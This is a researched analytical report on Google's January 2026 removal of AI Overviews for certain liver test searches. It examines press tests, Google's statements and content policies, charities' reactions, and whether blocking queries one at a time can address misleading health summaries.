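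| "what is the normal range for liver function tests" | The Guardian | Reported on 11 January | No AI Overview |
| "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" | The Guardian | Reported on 11 January | AI Overview for both |
| Both "lft" queries, and probably both "normal range" queries | TechCrunch | Several hours after the Guardian's report | No AI Overview; AI Mode on offer |
| Both "normal range" queries | Gizmodo | Morning of 13 January | No AI Overview; short excerpts instead |
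| "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" | Tom's Guide | Undated, after the Guardian's report | No AI Overview |

The excerpts that Gizmodo saw may have been featured snippets or just the lines of text under each link. Gizmodo did not report what they contained. An excerpt can also list normal values without any warning, so the same numbers may have stayed on the page. The accounts of TechCrunch's test don't describe AI Mode's answers either.

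### When did the summaries disappear?

The Guardian reported the removal on 11 January, but the day it happened is unknown. Google had seen at least some of the newspaper's examples by 2 January, because it had already complained of incomplete screenshots in its response to the first investigation. It could have switched off the liver summaries at any point between the Guardian's last successful search, which no outlet dates, and the 11 January report. Attack of the Fanboy's *Google just removed AI Overviews for certain medical searches* says Google "acted quickly" once confronted with the findings, which may be true, but the public record would be the same if Google had waited a week.

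Some writers distinguished what they saw from what they inferred. beSpacific's *Google pulls AI overviews for some medical searches* quotes The Verge as saying the results "appear to have been removed". ARY News' *Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data* (2026) uses nearly the same words.

The Guardian's searches for the variants are also undated. iAfrica says only that "lft reference range" could still trigger a summary "at the time of its testing", which might mean the day of publication or several days earlier. TechCrunch counted its "several hours" from publication. The gap between the two tests could therefore be much longer than a few hours, which would have given Google more time to change something.

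### Did the variants still work after 11 January?

Storyboard18 and iAfrica almost certainly retold TechCrunch's test without naming TechCrunch. Storyboard18 cited "independent checks" and iAfrica "subsequent searches", but both repeated TechCrunch's details that Google still offered AI Mode and that the Guardian's article was sometimes the top result. Someone who read all three reports might mistake this one test for three separate confirmations.

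In an article first published on 12 January and later updated, Business Standard wrote that summaries for the variants "initially continued to appear", but it did not say when they stopped. *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Accuracy Concerns*, a blog post from the search marketing company Stan Ventures, said a gap in Google's removal "did not last long". The post treats the change as a fix by Google, but TechCrunch had observed only that the summaries were missing when it looked.

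Other outlets kept saying that a reworded query would still bring up a summary. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), dated 12 January, said that small changes such as "lft reference range" still produced the same incorrect summaries. It attributed this to Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, citing the Guardian. *AI-generated health summaries removed after reports*, from the British diabetes charity DRWF, quotes Hebditch at greater length. She says that a misleading summary "may still be given" if someone asks the question differently, but she doesn't name a query. Android Authority seems to have merged her general warning with the Guardian's test.

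On the same day, Stuff (2026) wrote more cautiously that different phrasing "may still" generate summaries. eWeek wrote of "troubling gaps" in Google's safety measures. TechSpot correctly attributed the finding about variants to the Guardian but did not mention the later test. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information* said some users had found that variants "sometimes" still produced AI content. That could be new evidence, but the magazine did not identify the users, their queries or the date.

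None of these outlets described running its own search for a variant, so their repetition of the claim adds little to the Guardian's single observation, which came before TechCrunch's.

The hardest account to place is Okpanachi's, in *Search At Your Own Risk As Google’s AI Hallucinates Liver Test*, published by the website Talk Android. Okpanachi wrote that the original queries no longer produced summaries but that "LFT reference range" still gave "the same wrong advice". According to the article, the summary for the liver blood tests query listed normal ranges for ALT, AST, ALP, bilirubin, albumin and total protein, taken from the website of Max Healthcare, an Indian hospital group. Some of the article's images are credited to Talk Android, so someone at the site may well have seen a live summary. But the article has no date, and Okpanachi does not say who ran the searches. The list also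 came from a query that had since lost its summary, and Okpanachi does not describe the summary for "LFT reference range" in similar detail. If Talk Android did get a summary for "LFT reference range" after TechCrunch's test, then summaries for the variant queries had not disappeared permanently, or not for everyone.

### Which summaries stayed online?

The first investigation had criticised summaries on four subjects, but the reported removals concerned only one, liver tests. According to DRWF, the Guardian found that summaries on cancer and mental health were still available, including ones that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". The experts had used "really dangerous" to describe the advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Google told the newspaper that it had left these summaries up because they linked to well-known, reputable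 sources. TechSpot wrote that Google had removed summaries for "several health queries", but its examples were the two liver queries.

Tom's Guide ran the only outside check of a cancer summary in this coverage. Its search for vaginal cancer symptoms still brought up an AI Overview, but the text now "makes the distinction on pap tests", which screen for cervical cancer. On that point, it was better than the summary the Guardian had shown to the Eve Appeal.

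Google may have corrected the mistake, but the improvement could also have been luck. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, based on a study of more than 2,600 interactions, notes that an AI Overview is a fresh response to each search. Tom's Guide may also have typed a slightly different query, since it describes a search for "vaginal cancer symptoms" and the Guardian searched for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests". Repeating both queries a few dozen times would have shown whether the old mistake still appeared.

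The outlets that reran liver searches did not report rerunning those about pancreatic cancer or psychosis. The Guardian's report is therefore the only evidence that the pancreatic cancer summary, the most clearly harmful of its examples, stayed online.

### What could explain the pattern?

Google has not explained how these summaries disappeared, so any account of the mechanism is inferred from a handful of searches. Four explanations are plausible, and a tester would expect to see different results under each.

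| Possible explanation | "Normal range" queries | "lft" queries after 11 January | A wording that no outlet had printed | The same queries weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google blocked exact phrases | No summary | Summary, unless Google added these phrases too | Summary | No change |
| Google later added a wider rule for questions about liver test ranges | No summary | No summary | No summary | No change |
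| Summaries come and go by time, place or user | Mixed results | Mixed results | Mixed results | Mixed results |
| News coverage changed the search results | Fewer summaries while the articles rank high | Fewer summaries while the articles rank high | Summary, unless the articles rank high there too | Summaries return as the articles drop |

A block on exact phrases fits everything the Guardian saw. The two queries connected with its investigation had lost their summaries, but two variants had not. Google already had a process for removing individual responses that broke its policies, so it would not have needed to build anything new. TechCrunch's result rules out the possibility that Google blocked only those two phrases, but Google could have added the variants to a list within minutes once the Guardian had published them.

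Business Standard gave one of the removed queries as "What is the normal range for liver function test?", with a singular "test" and a question mark. If Google matched phrases strictly, its filter would treat this wording as a new query, though a looser filter might ignore the punctuation and the missing "s". A reader who copied the query from Business Standard and got a summary could have thought that Google had reversed the removal.

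A wider rule would also explain the published results, if Google introduced it between the Guardian's test of the variants and TechCrunch's. It would fit the preference Google stated in its 2024 post about glue and rocks for changes that improve broad sets of queries. The rule might have covered every question about liver test ranges, and possibly other blood tests as well.

TechCrunch's test cannot show whether Google applied a wider rule or blocked a longer list of phrases. Judging from the retellings, TechCrunch tried only wordings that the Guardian had already printed, and those would have lost their summaries either way. A search that no newspaper had mentioned, such as "what should my liver results be", would have been more informative. A summary for that search would have suggested a list of phrases, while a missing summary would have been only weak evidence of a wider rule, because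 many searches never trigger one.

Ordinary variation is a poor explanation for the missing summaries on the "normal range" queries. The charities had complained about the liver blood tests query in 2025, and the Guardian later criticised its summary too, so the query had triggered summaries over many months. Gizmodo, Tom's Guide and probably TechCrunch later tested it and got no summary. The Guardian's own blank result should not count, because the newspaper would have had no removal to report without it. If the query triggered a summary on half of all searches, independently each time, three testers in a row would get none one time in eight. At 80% of searches, that would happen one time in 125.

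Chance explains the variants much better, because there is only one result on each side. If the two "lft" queries tended to gain and lose their summaries together, and had them half the time, the Guardian would see both summaries and TechCrunch neither in one case out of four, even without any change at Google.

Location may matter too. The Guardian is British and TechCrunch is American, and Google might have shown summaries for the variants in one country but not the other. The liver blood tests query seems to have produced no summary in either country, if the UK editor of Tom's Guide searched from Britain and Gizmodo from the United States. There is no such pair of results for the variants after 11 January. The published accounts also leave out whether the testers had signed in to Google accounts and what devices they used.

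The news coverage could have caused some summaries to disappear without anyone at Google deciding to remove them. Few web pages would contain the awkward phrase "lft test reference range" word for word, so an article that quoted it could easily become the top result, as the Guardian's did in several of TechCrunch's searches. Because the model writes from pages that rank well, it would then be working partly from a news story about bad summaries, which is a poor source for an answer about liver enzymes. Google's quality threshold or its limits on summaries for breaking news could then have kept a summary from appearing.

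This explanation is weaker for the "normal range" queries, which lost their summaries before the 11 January article was published. Coverage of the first investigation would have to have caused their disappearance, and there is no report of what those searches returned between 2 and 11 January. The Guardian's article would probably also appear at the top of the page if Google had deliberately switched the summaries off, so its position doesn't favour either explanation.

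Google most likely acted on the two "normal range" queries, because the liver blood tests summary had been around for a long time and later testers consistently failed to find it. The evidence on the variants is too limited to favour any of the four explanations, and more than one may be true. For example, Google could have blocked two phrases by hand while news coverage displaced the summaries for the others.

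Separating the explanations would have required a larger test in the same week, with published and unpublished wordings each searched many times from several places and accounts. NHS Knowledge and Library Services describes an evaluation of AI Overviews and AI Mode in which 13 volunteers worked through a structured test script. A group that size could have run the four liver queries and a dozen rewordings in an afternoon.

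No one appears to have published a dated test of the four queries run after 13 January. New searches would help only a little now, because Google has since changed the model behind AI Overviews and could have changed its rules too.

The latest dated comment on these searches came from the British Liver Trust on 29 January. The charity wrote that Google had "adjusted" its summaries about liver blood tests, and its chief executive, Pamela Healy, welcomed "improvements" in them. She warned that a question asked in a different way might still bring up a misleading summary. The Trust did not mention a new search, so its statement does not show what Google was displaying at the end of January. The word "improvements" could mean that summaries had returned to the "normal range" queries with better text, or the Trust may have reworded an old quotation. Healy's statement closely follows Hebditch's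 earlier one, down to the opening "This is excellent news", and the main difference is that Hebditch had welcomed the "removal" of the summaries.

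## What did Google say, and how far does it explain the removal?

Google commented on the Guardian's examples several times in January 2026 but never explained why the two liver test summaries disappeared. It defended many of the examples and described in general terms what it does when a summary is inadequate.

### The statements in order

Google's first response appeared in the investigation of 2 January. A spokesperson told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", Search Engine Journal reported. Google said that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It also said the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful, and that their accuracy was "on a par" with other Search features such as featured snippets. It promised to act under its policies when a summary misread a web page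 or missed context.

In its statement for the Guardian's article of 11 January, Google declined to discuss the missing liver summaries. "We do not comment on individual removals within Search," it said, according to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*. It added that where AI Overviews "miss some context", it works on "broad improvements" and also takes action under its policies "where appropriate".

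On the same day, Google spokesperson Davis Thompson gave a longer statement to The Verge, which added it to its report. Gizmodo received the same text by email. Google now said that its "internal team of clinicians" had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Tom's Guide obtained further details, including the standard the clinicians used and a defence of the pancreatic cancer summary.

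Google's complaint about screenshots is reasonable, since the missing warning could have been just outside the image. But it weakens Google's defence as much as it weakens the criticism, because the clinicians reviewed "what's been shared with us", which presumably means the same screenshots. If those left out too much to judge a summary by, the clinicians couldn't have confirmed that it was right. Google could have settled the matter by publishing the full summaries, but none of these outlets reports that it did.

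The "vast majority" claim is about AI Overviews in general. It may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the two liver summaries were part of that majority.

Google first compared AI Overviews with featured snippets in its May 2024 post about the glue and rocks answers, citing internal tests. It has changed the model since then, and the reports of its January statement mention no newer tests. Matching featured snippets also wouldn't show that AI Overviews are reliable, because the two features could be equally unreliable.

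For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues sent Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. On the 322 results pages that showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, the two were inconsistent about a third of the time. They gave conflicting numbers on 18.7% of these pages and directly contradicted each other on 1.8%. If at least one answer was wrong in each of those cases, and the two features were equally accurate, each was wrong on at least a tenth of the pages. This estimate may be too high, because reputable sources can give different numbers, as they do for liver tests. Still, it is not very reassuring if AI Overviews are as accurate as featured snippets on medical questions.

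### What did the clinicians check?

Google said "in many instances" without specifying how many summaries the clinicians reviewed, how many failed, or whether the liver summaries were among the failures. The phrase suggests that the clinicians found fault with some examples, though Google may have used "many" only to avoid claiming "all". Google also did not say when the review took place. If the clinicians finished it before the liver summaries disappeared, it may have led to the removal, but they could also have finished it afterwards.

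Google told Tom's Guide that the team had used the "NAM credible sources framework". This appears to refer to *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, a paper from a project that the US National Academy of Medicine began in March 2021. YouTube, which Google owns, sponsored the project. The authors received no payment for it, and YouTube's representatives attended only the first hour of one of their closed meetings. The paper is not an official recommendation of the academy.

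The authors wanted to help social media platforms identify organisations likely to provide good health information. Under their principles, a credible source follows the best available science, limits conflicts of interest, and is open about its errors and the limits of its information. They deliberately assessed organisations and left their content for later work. They write that a source's credibility is "at most, an indicator of information quality and by no means a guarantee".

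This makes the framework a poor test of an AI Overview. It can help a clinician decide whether Johns Hopkins University is a good source on pancreatic cancer, but not whether a language model has summarised a Johns Hopkins page correctly. It also covers only government and non-profit organisations based in the United States. If Talk Android's account is right, the ranges in the liver blood tests summary came from an Indian hospital group. The clinicians must have used some other standard, or their own judgement, to conclude that the information itself was "not inaccurate".

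A summary can be "not inaccurate" and still leave out context. If it gave 40 U/L as the upper limit for ALT, a clinician who compared it with a reputable web page would probably judge it accurate, but a woman with cirrhosis and an ALT of 30 could read it and skip her follow-up appointment.

The result of a review therefore depends on what Google asked its clinicians to check. They might have checked whether any sentence was false, or whether a patient could draw a dangerous conclusion from the overview as a whole. Google's statement seems to address the first question, while the British Liver Trust was mostly worried about the second.

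The same defence is weaker for the pancreatic cancer summary. Google told Tom's Guide that the summary accurately cited reputable sources, namely Johns Hopkins and a pancreatic cancer organisation that cites the Cedars-Sinai medical centre. It called the topic of fatty foods "nuanced depending on the patient's individual situation", and said the summary described different types of fatty food so that users could work out what applied to them. EMARKETER similarly said the advice was not wrong but lacked crucial context.

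But unlike a number that lacks a caveat, the instruction to "avoid high-fat foods" contradicts current guidance. Patients could not learn from a list of fatty foods whether they are eating enough or taking enough enzymes. The full summary may have covered these points, but Google did not mention them in its defence.

### Which policy could justify a removal?

Google publishes two levels of content policy for Search. The first applies to everything, including ordinary web pages, and covers matters such as spam, child abuse imagery and legal removals. The second is stricter and applies to Search features, such as information panels. Google explains in *Maximize access to information* that people may find these features more credible because of how they look.

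Two of the stricter rules on Google's policy page concern health. Google does not allow content that contradicts "scientific or medical consensus and evidence-based best practices". It also bans content that could "directly facilitate serious and immediate harm", and gives eating disorders as one example.

It is not certain that these rules apply to AI Overviews. Common Sense Media pointed out in 2026 that Google's search content policies mention neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode. In its March 2025 paper on the two features, Google wrote that AI Overviews follow its overall policies and "some of" those for features like featured snippets, but it did not list which. The rules for featured snippets include the one on medical content, plus another that snippets should not contradict expert consensus on medical topics. The medical rule therefore probably covers AI Overviews.

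Google could also withhold a summary without finding any violation, because it aims to show one only when it is confident of the quality. The three possible grounds fit the Guardian's examples differently:

| Possible ground | Liver test summaries (removed) | Pancreatic cancer summary (kept) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicts medical consensus | Fits if a range was wrong, but not if the only fault was a missing warning | Fits, because the advice contradicts current guidance |
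| Could directly cause serious and immediate harm | Poor fit, because the harm would come later, through missed care | Arguable, because weight loss can make treatment harder to tolerate |
| Google lacks confidence in the quality | Fits | Fits |

The Guardian found that Google had kept the pancreatic cancer summary, which should have been the first one removed if Google had applied its medical rule consistently. The content policies alone therefore cannot explain why Google removed some summaries and kept others.

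Low confidence is an explanation that fits more easily with Google's statements. Google could believe that every number in the liver summaries was correct and still decide that a bare list of ranges was a poor answer. It made a similar change in 2024, when it restricted summaries for queries where they had not proved helpful.

Google evidently also hides some summaries after writing them. Hu and colleagues found 157 hidden summaries in the code of the results pages they studied. About 16% of these had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible summaries. The hidden summaries also agreed with the featured snippet less often (31% compared with 67%), and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Some of the pages with hidden summaries had a banner stating that no AI Overview was available, while others had no banner or summary. The study does not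 show what rule Google uses to hide summaries.

"Action under our policies" probably means something narrower. In *Maximize access to information*, Google writes that it relies mostly on automated systems, and that people review content that breaks the rules and block it in "limited and well-defined situations". If Google's staff removed the liver summaries this way, they must have decided that the summaries broke a rule. The summaries would then presumably fall outside the "many instances" in which the clinicians found nothing inaccurate.

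If Google instead changed the conditions for showing a summary, the removal could count as one of its "broad improvements", though that description would be generous if the two variants the Guardian tested still triggered summaries afterwards. Google's statements are consistent with either possibility, so they do little to explain the removal.

### Why did Google keep the other summaries?

Google told the Guardian that the summaries on cancer and mental health drew on reputable sources and informed people when it was important to seek expert advice, TechSpot reported. But on 2 January Google had said almost the same about the Guardian's examples as a group, apparently including the liver summaries. If so, these claims cannot explain why only the cancer and mental health summaries stayed. Perhaps Google looked more closely and found that the liver summaries did not meet these standards, or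 perhaps it used another standard that it did not disclose.

The part about expert advice is easier to check. After the removals, the Guardian looked at where Google places its health warnings, in an article by its journalist Gregory that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. The Guardian found no disclaimer in the part of the summary that users see first. Users had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text to find one, in a smaller and lighter font. It told them, "For medical advice or a diagnosis, consult a professional," and warned that AI responses may include mistakes.

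Google did not deny any of this, but a spokesperson rejected the suggestion that AI Overviews fail to point people to professional help. The spokesperson said that, besides the disclaimer, the summaries themselves "frequently" mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate".

The Guardian's finding and Google's reply can both be true, because the Guardian described where Google puts a standard disclaimer, while Google was also talking about advice that the model writes into individual summaries. The Irish Examiner reprint does not state how many searches the Guardian ran, so it gives no estimate of how often summaries include such advice.

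Hu and colleagues found that 89% of the visible AI Overviews in their April 2025 sample contained no suggestion to consult a health professional. About 9% presented a consultation as necessary or important, and 2% mentioned it as an option. The share presenting it as necessary or important was higher, between 13% and 21%, for yes-or-no questions that the researchers worded in positive, negative and neutral ways, such as whether juice is safe for infants. These figures do not fit Google's word "frequently" very well, but Google also said "when appropriate", and many questions about babies do not call for a doctor. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need the advice.

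Common Sense Media avoided part of this problem by choosing prompts that clearly warranted help. Between May and July 2026, its researchers used test accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. They identified 214 mental health prompts in which the user disclosed clear symptoms, dangerous behaviour or a crisis. AI Overviews gave a suitable hotline or medical referral for 58% of them. The figure was 47% for prompts about psychosis and 38% for those about eating disorders, the two mental health subjects in the Guardian's investigation.

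The researchers often typed statements such as "I feel better after I vomit", whereas the Guardian's examples came from health searches, and the tests took place months later. The results therefore don't establish whether the summaries Google kept in January included good advice, but they do show that its summaries did not reliably recommend help when people needed it. Google told Common Sense Media that it had since made changes to address some of the prompts. The organisation had not checked those changes before publishing.

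The position of a warning matters because many people stop reading early. Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher quoted in the Guardian's article, said that an immediate summary reassures people, which discourages them from searching further or clicking "Show more". Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the disclaimer at the top, in the same size as the other text. Even a prominent disclaimer might not have been enough for the liver queries if it only gave a general instruction to consult a professional, because people with those results have often seen one already. They need to know that normal numbers are no reason to cancel the next appointment.

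Google gives more useful warnings on its help pages. It writes on one page that its health information is not personalised advice and "doesn't apply to everyone", which is close to what the British Liver Trust wanted readers of the liver summaries to know. It admits on another that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and suggests asking several versions of a question. In January 2026, a person who got no summary for a liver query might have found one by following that suggestion and rewording the query.

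### The end of "What People Suggest"

Google also withdrew What People Suggest, a health search feature it had launched on mobile phones in the United States in March 2025. The feature used AI to sort comments from sites such as Reddit and X into themes, so that someone with arthritis, for example, could see how others with the condition exercised. According to The Health Care Blog (2025), a version of Gemini screened out claims that contradicted medical consensus and could be harmful, and panels of doctors assessed samples of the responses before launch.

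The Guardian reported on 16 March 2026 that Google had dropped "What People Suggest", according to KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the decision who said Google had ended the feature after a trial run, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes ‘What People Suggest,’ Expands Health AI Tools*. Google confirmed the removal and called it part of a "broader simplification" of the results page. It said the decision had "nothing to do with the quality or safety of the feature" in a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Removes "What People Suggest" Health SERP Feature* (2026).

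Google said that the What People Suggest feature had ended months earlier and that it had announced its plans to simplify the page. When the Guardian asked where it had announced them, a spokesperson pointed to a November 2025 post by John Mueller, who works with website owners for Google. TechSpot reported that the post does not mention What People Suggest. Google may have been simplifying the page, but readers could not have learned from the post that this feature would be removed.

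None of these reports links the decision to the liver summaries. If Google dropped the feature around the time of Mueller's post, it did so before the Guardian published its investigation in January. Google also confirmed that it had dropped the feature and denied that safety was the reason, but it had done neither for the liver summaries.

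## How did charities, the press and the search industry judge the removal?

The charities that had complained about the liver summaries welcomed their removal but thought Google had done too little. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust called the removal "excellent news" but also, according to DRWF, "nit-picking a single search result". She argued that Google could switch off one summary without addressing the bigger problem of AI Overviews for health. Sue Farrington, who chairs the Patient Information Forum, called the removal "a good result" but "only the very first step" towards maintaining trust in Google's health results.

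Both organisations had helped bring about the removal. The charities presented their 2025 report to Google that July, and the forum worked with the Guardian on its articles in early 2026, according to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. The report covered the liver blood tests query, so Google had the complaint about six months before the summary disappeared.

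On 29 January, the British Liver Trust credited the joint work of health organisations and wrote that "expert-led feedback can lead to meaningful change". The timing suggests that publicity had more effect than their feedback, because the summary was apparently still appearing months after the charities' presentation but was gone within nine days of the Guardian's first article.

The charities' demands have changed since 2025, when they wanted Google to suspend all AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it had resolved the accuracy and safety problems. In January 2026 the British Liver Trust made milder requests, for links to NHS-approved advice, priority for verified UK sources, and clear disclaimers. The Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* reports that 115 organisations wrote to the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,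 on 2 November 2026. They asked the government to agree minimum safety standards with AI companies, and wanted guidance on high-risk topics where users should be sent to trusted information and support. Neither of the later lists includes a suspension, perhaps because the charities had concluded that Google would never agree to one.

Some health organisations suggested ways to work around the AI summaries, though these help only people who already distrust them. The British Heart Foundation's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI summaries on search engines* includes advice from Sophie Randall, director of the Patient Information Forum, to add "UK" to health searches. According to the forum, the Eve Appeal suggested adding "-AI" to the end of a Google search.

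The charities also have a stake in the dispute, because AI Overviews take visitors from their websites. Blood Cancer UK said that views of its leukaemia page had fallen by 53%, while views of its general information hub had stayed fairly stable (McPhee, 2026, *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*). The charity took this as a sign that AI Overviews were replacing narrow, factual searches. In the Patient Information Forum's 2025 survey, one organisation in ten said that falling traffic was affecting its income. Many of the organisations asking Google to prioritise certified UK sources would regain readers if it did so, and the forum itself runs a certification scheme.

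This is a reason to examine the charities' proposed remedies closely. News publishers have a similar interest. Health is the subject most vulnerable to losing clicks to AI Overviews, according to data in *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026).

### Did the headlines match the facts?

Most articles named the two liver queries, but several headlines implied a much larger change. TechBriefly's was *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026), MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's was "Google Pulls AI Health Summaries", and DRWF's was equally unqualified. eWeek's headline, "Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries", implied the broadest change. Someone who read only the headlines could have concluded that Google had largely stopped summarising medical information, although the Guardian had found that Google's summaries on cancer and mental health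 were still online.

The Independent's headline, *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, is literally true because Google removed two, but few readers would guess that the number was so small. Thurrott and Gizmodo avoided this problem by writing "some", and Storyboard18 used "select" in *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*.

Android Authority was clearest about the scale. Its summary said that Google had removed AI Overviews only for specific flagged phrases, "not health searches as a whole". Its headline was less precise, saying that Google had removed results that gave "alarming" medical advice. This could suggest that Google had also removed the advice on pancreatic cancer.

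Some descriptions also exaggerated the event. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) called the removal a "rare rollback", but Google had already cut back AI Overviews for health searches in 2024, apparently on a larger scale. eWeek wrote of misinformation that "could literally kill patients", which is possible, but a subheading also referred to "deadly errors", although nobody had identified a patient harmed by a summary.

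Gizmodo's article discussed the removal alongside other AI companies' rush into health care. OpenAI had just said that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asked it something about health care every week. Days later, the company launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a person's medical records. On 12 January, the day after the Guardian reported the removal, Anthropic announced tools that let its Claude chatbot explain a patient's lab results in plain language.

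A patient who no longer got a summary about liver tests from Google could ask a chatbot the same question. That might be better, because a chatbot given the full report would have the laboratory's own ranges and the patient's age and sex. But it could also omit the warning that was missing from Google's summaries.

EMARKETER thought Google would not want its models to be seen as giving faulty health advice just as its competitors were launching health products. This is a plausible motive for acting, but it doesn't explain why Google chose the liver summaries. Bad advice on cancer would presumably hurt its image at least as much, and Google kept the cancer summaries.

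### What did the search trade think?

Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal, writing after the first investigation but before the Guardian reported the removal, argued that health errors matter more when they appear above the ranked results. Publishers had spent years investing in documented medical expertise, and Google's own text now faced the same scrutiny as theirs. Southern inferred from Google's response that the company expected people to judge AI Overviews by the same standard as its other search features.

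EMARKETER took a milder view of the errors, concluding that some AI answers on health may omit important context "rather than be wholly unreliable". That fairly describes a list of liver test ranges without a warning, but it describes the pancreatic cancer advice less well.

Hannah van Kolfschooten, who researches AI, health and law at the University of Basel, called the risks of AI Overviews "structural, not anecdotal", as quoted in eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*. She was responding to a study of German health searches, published later in January, which found that AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other source. She thought AI Overviews favoured visible and popular content over medically reliable content. Google replied that it looks for good material in any format and that health authorities and doctors also publish on YouTube, according to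 Patient Safety Learning. It added that results from Germany could not be extrapolated to other regions.

If Google's way of choosing sources is biased, removing AI Overviews from two queries would not correct that bias. Google said in 2024 that AI Overviews show only information backed up by "top web results". If the errors came from highly ranked but unreliable pages, the summaries should mostly cite sites that rank well for the same query.

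Xu and colleagues found a looser connection between the summaries' sources and the first page of results. Of the domains that summaries cited, 29.8% did not appear on that page. The cited domains also scored higher for credibility than those on the first page, with averages for health queries of 0.737 and 0.645 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is evidence against a simple popularity bias, but the researchers had scores for only about 60% of the cited links, and many of the unscored links were to social platforms. Only 278 of their 55,393 queries were about health.

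The sources seem to explain part of what was wrong with the liver summary. The British Liver Trust's entry in the Patient Information Forum's 2025 report said that three of the summary's references were American and one was Indian, and that the ranges could differ from British ones by up to a factor of 10. The missing warning is harder to trace, because the cited pages may not have contained one or the model may have dropped it.

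### Can Google fix the problem one query at a time?

Hebditch's most practical objection was that someone could ask the same question differently. A rough count gives an idea of how many ways there are to do that. Suppose people use:

- four names for the tests: liver function tests, liver blood tests, LFT and liver panel
- four terms for the values: normal range, reference range, normal values and normal levels
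- three sentence forms: "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", "what counts as the normal range for liver blood tests" and the bare keywords "liver blood tests normal range"

This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 phrasings. The Guardian first reported the removal of two, or about 4%.

Even 48 phrasings is too low a count, because the list leaves out "LFT test", a fifth name for the test. The list therefore includes "lft reference range", one of the two variants that the Guardian tried, but not the other, "lft test reference range". Adding the fifth name brings the count to 60. If people can also add "for women", "for men" or "over 60", or add nothing, the count rises to 240.

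However, many of these phrasings would never have triggered a summary. In the sample collected by Xu and colleagues, 60.6% of queries beginning with "what" triggered one, compared with about 13% to 19% of three- to five-word queries that were not questions. Of the 46 phrasings left after the first two removals, 30 begin with "what" and 16 are keywords, so at those rates about 21 would still bring up a summary. The true number could well be higher, because the sample consisted of trending queries, half of them about sport, and both of the Guardian's keyword variants triggered summaries.

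The count also gives every phrasing equal weight, whereas real searches probably concentrate on a few. If the most common phrasing were twice as common as the second, three times as common as the third, and so on, the top ten of the 48 would account for about 66% of searches. Blocking AI Overviews for only the top two, or 4% of the phrasings, would have removed them from about 34% of searches.

But Google may not have blocked the most common queries. The two queries became known because a charity and a newspaper had tried them, and the outlets that reported the removal gave no search volumes. If the two ranked tenth and twentieth, blocking them would affect only about 3% of searches. Searches may also be spreading out over more phrasings. Liz Reid of Google told Search Engine Land that AI Overviews had led to "meaningfully longer queries" and more natural language, and a long question can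 be phrased in many more ways than a short one.

But Google doesn't have to match exact words. It could use a language model to list likely rewordings of a query and remove the summaries for all of them. It isn't known whether Google did anything like this in January. The Independent reported that Google was reviewing the two "lft" examples, which could have led to a longer list of phrases or a broader block. Rewording is a serious problem for a short list of exact phrases, but removing summaries by query could still work.

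A harder problem is that somebody has to find each bad summary first. The MS Society found the error about multiple sclerosis only by chance. Users probably won't do much better, because someone who needs to look up a normal range is unlikely to notice that it is wrong.

There is still a good case for removing single summaries. Once Google decides to remove one, it doesn't have to retrain a model or wait for a new source page. In the liver case, the delay seems to have been in making that decision. Even if the removal covered only a small share of searches, it protected people who made those searches the next day.

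It also leaves useful summaries in place, though their value is disputed. Google said in 2024 that people were more satisfied with their search results when they had AI Overviews. The randomised experiment cited by Xu and colleagues found no such increase. The experiment covered searches in general, so a good summary might still help someone with a medical question. But the result suggests that Google could remove more summaries than it did without making most users less satisfied.

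### Would a wider switch-off or a better answer have worked?

Google could have switched off a whole class of queries, or corrected the answer itself.

| | Remove single queries | Switch off a class | Correct the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Fast once Google decides | Fast once Google has defined the class | Slow, because it needs medical review and repeated testing |
| Reworded questions | Missed unless Google blocks them too | Covered if Google recognises them | Covered if the correction holds for every wording |
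| Main cost | Someone must find each bad summary | Good summaries disappear as well | Experts must work through each topic, and people still see bad answers if the correction fails |

The charities' 2025 proposal to suspend all health summaries in the UK is the broadest version of switching off summaries for a whole class of searches. It would have removed the pancreatic cancer advice and the liver ranges without anyone having to find either. It would also have removed every accurate summary, including the corrected one about multiple sclerosis. People would have relied on the ordinary results, which also contain errors, on chatbots, or on AI Mode if the suspension didn't cover it.

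Google would also have to decide which queries are about health. "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" is easy to classify, but "I'm being spied on", one of Mind's examples, is not. The charities asked Google in 2025 whether its search engine could identify health questions.

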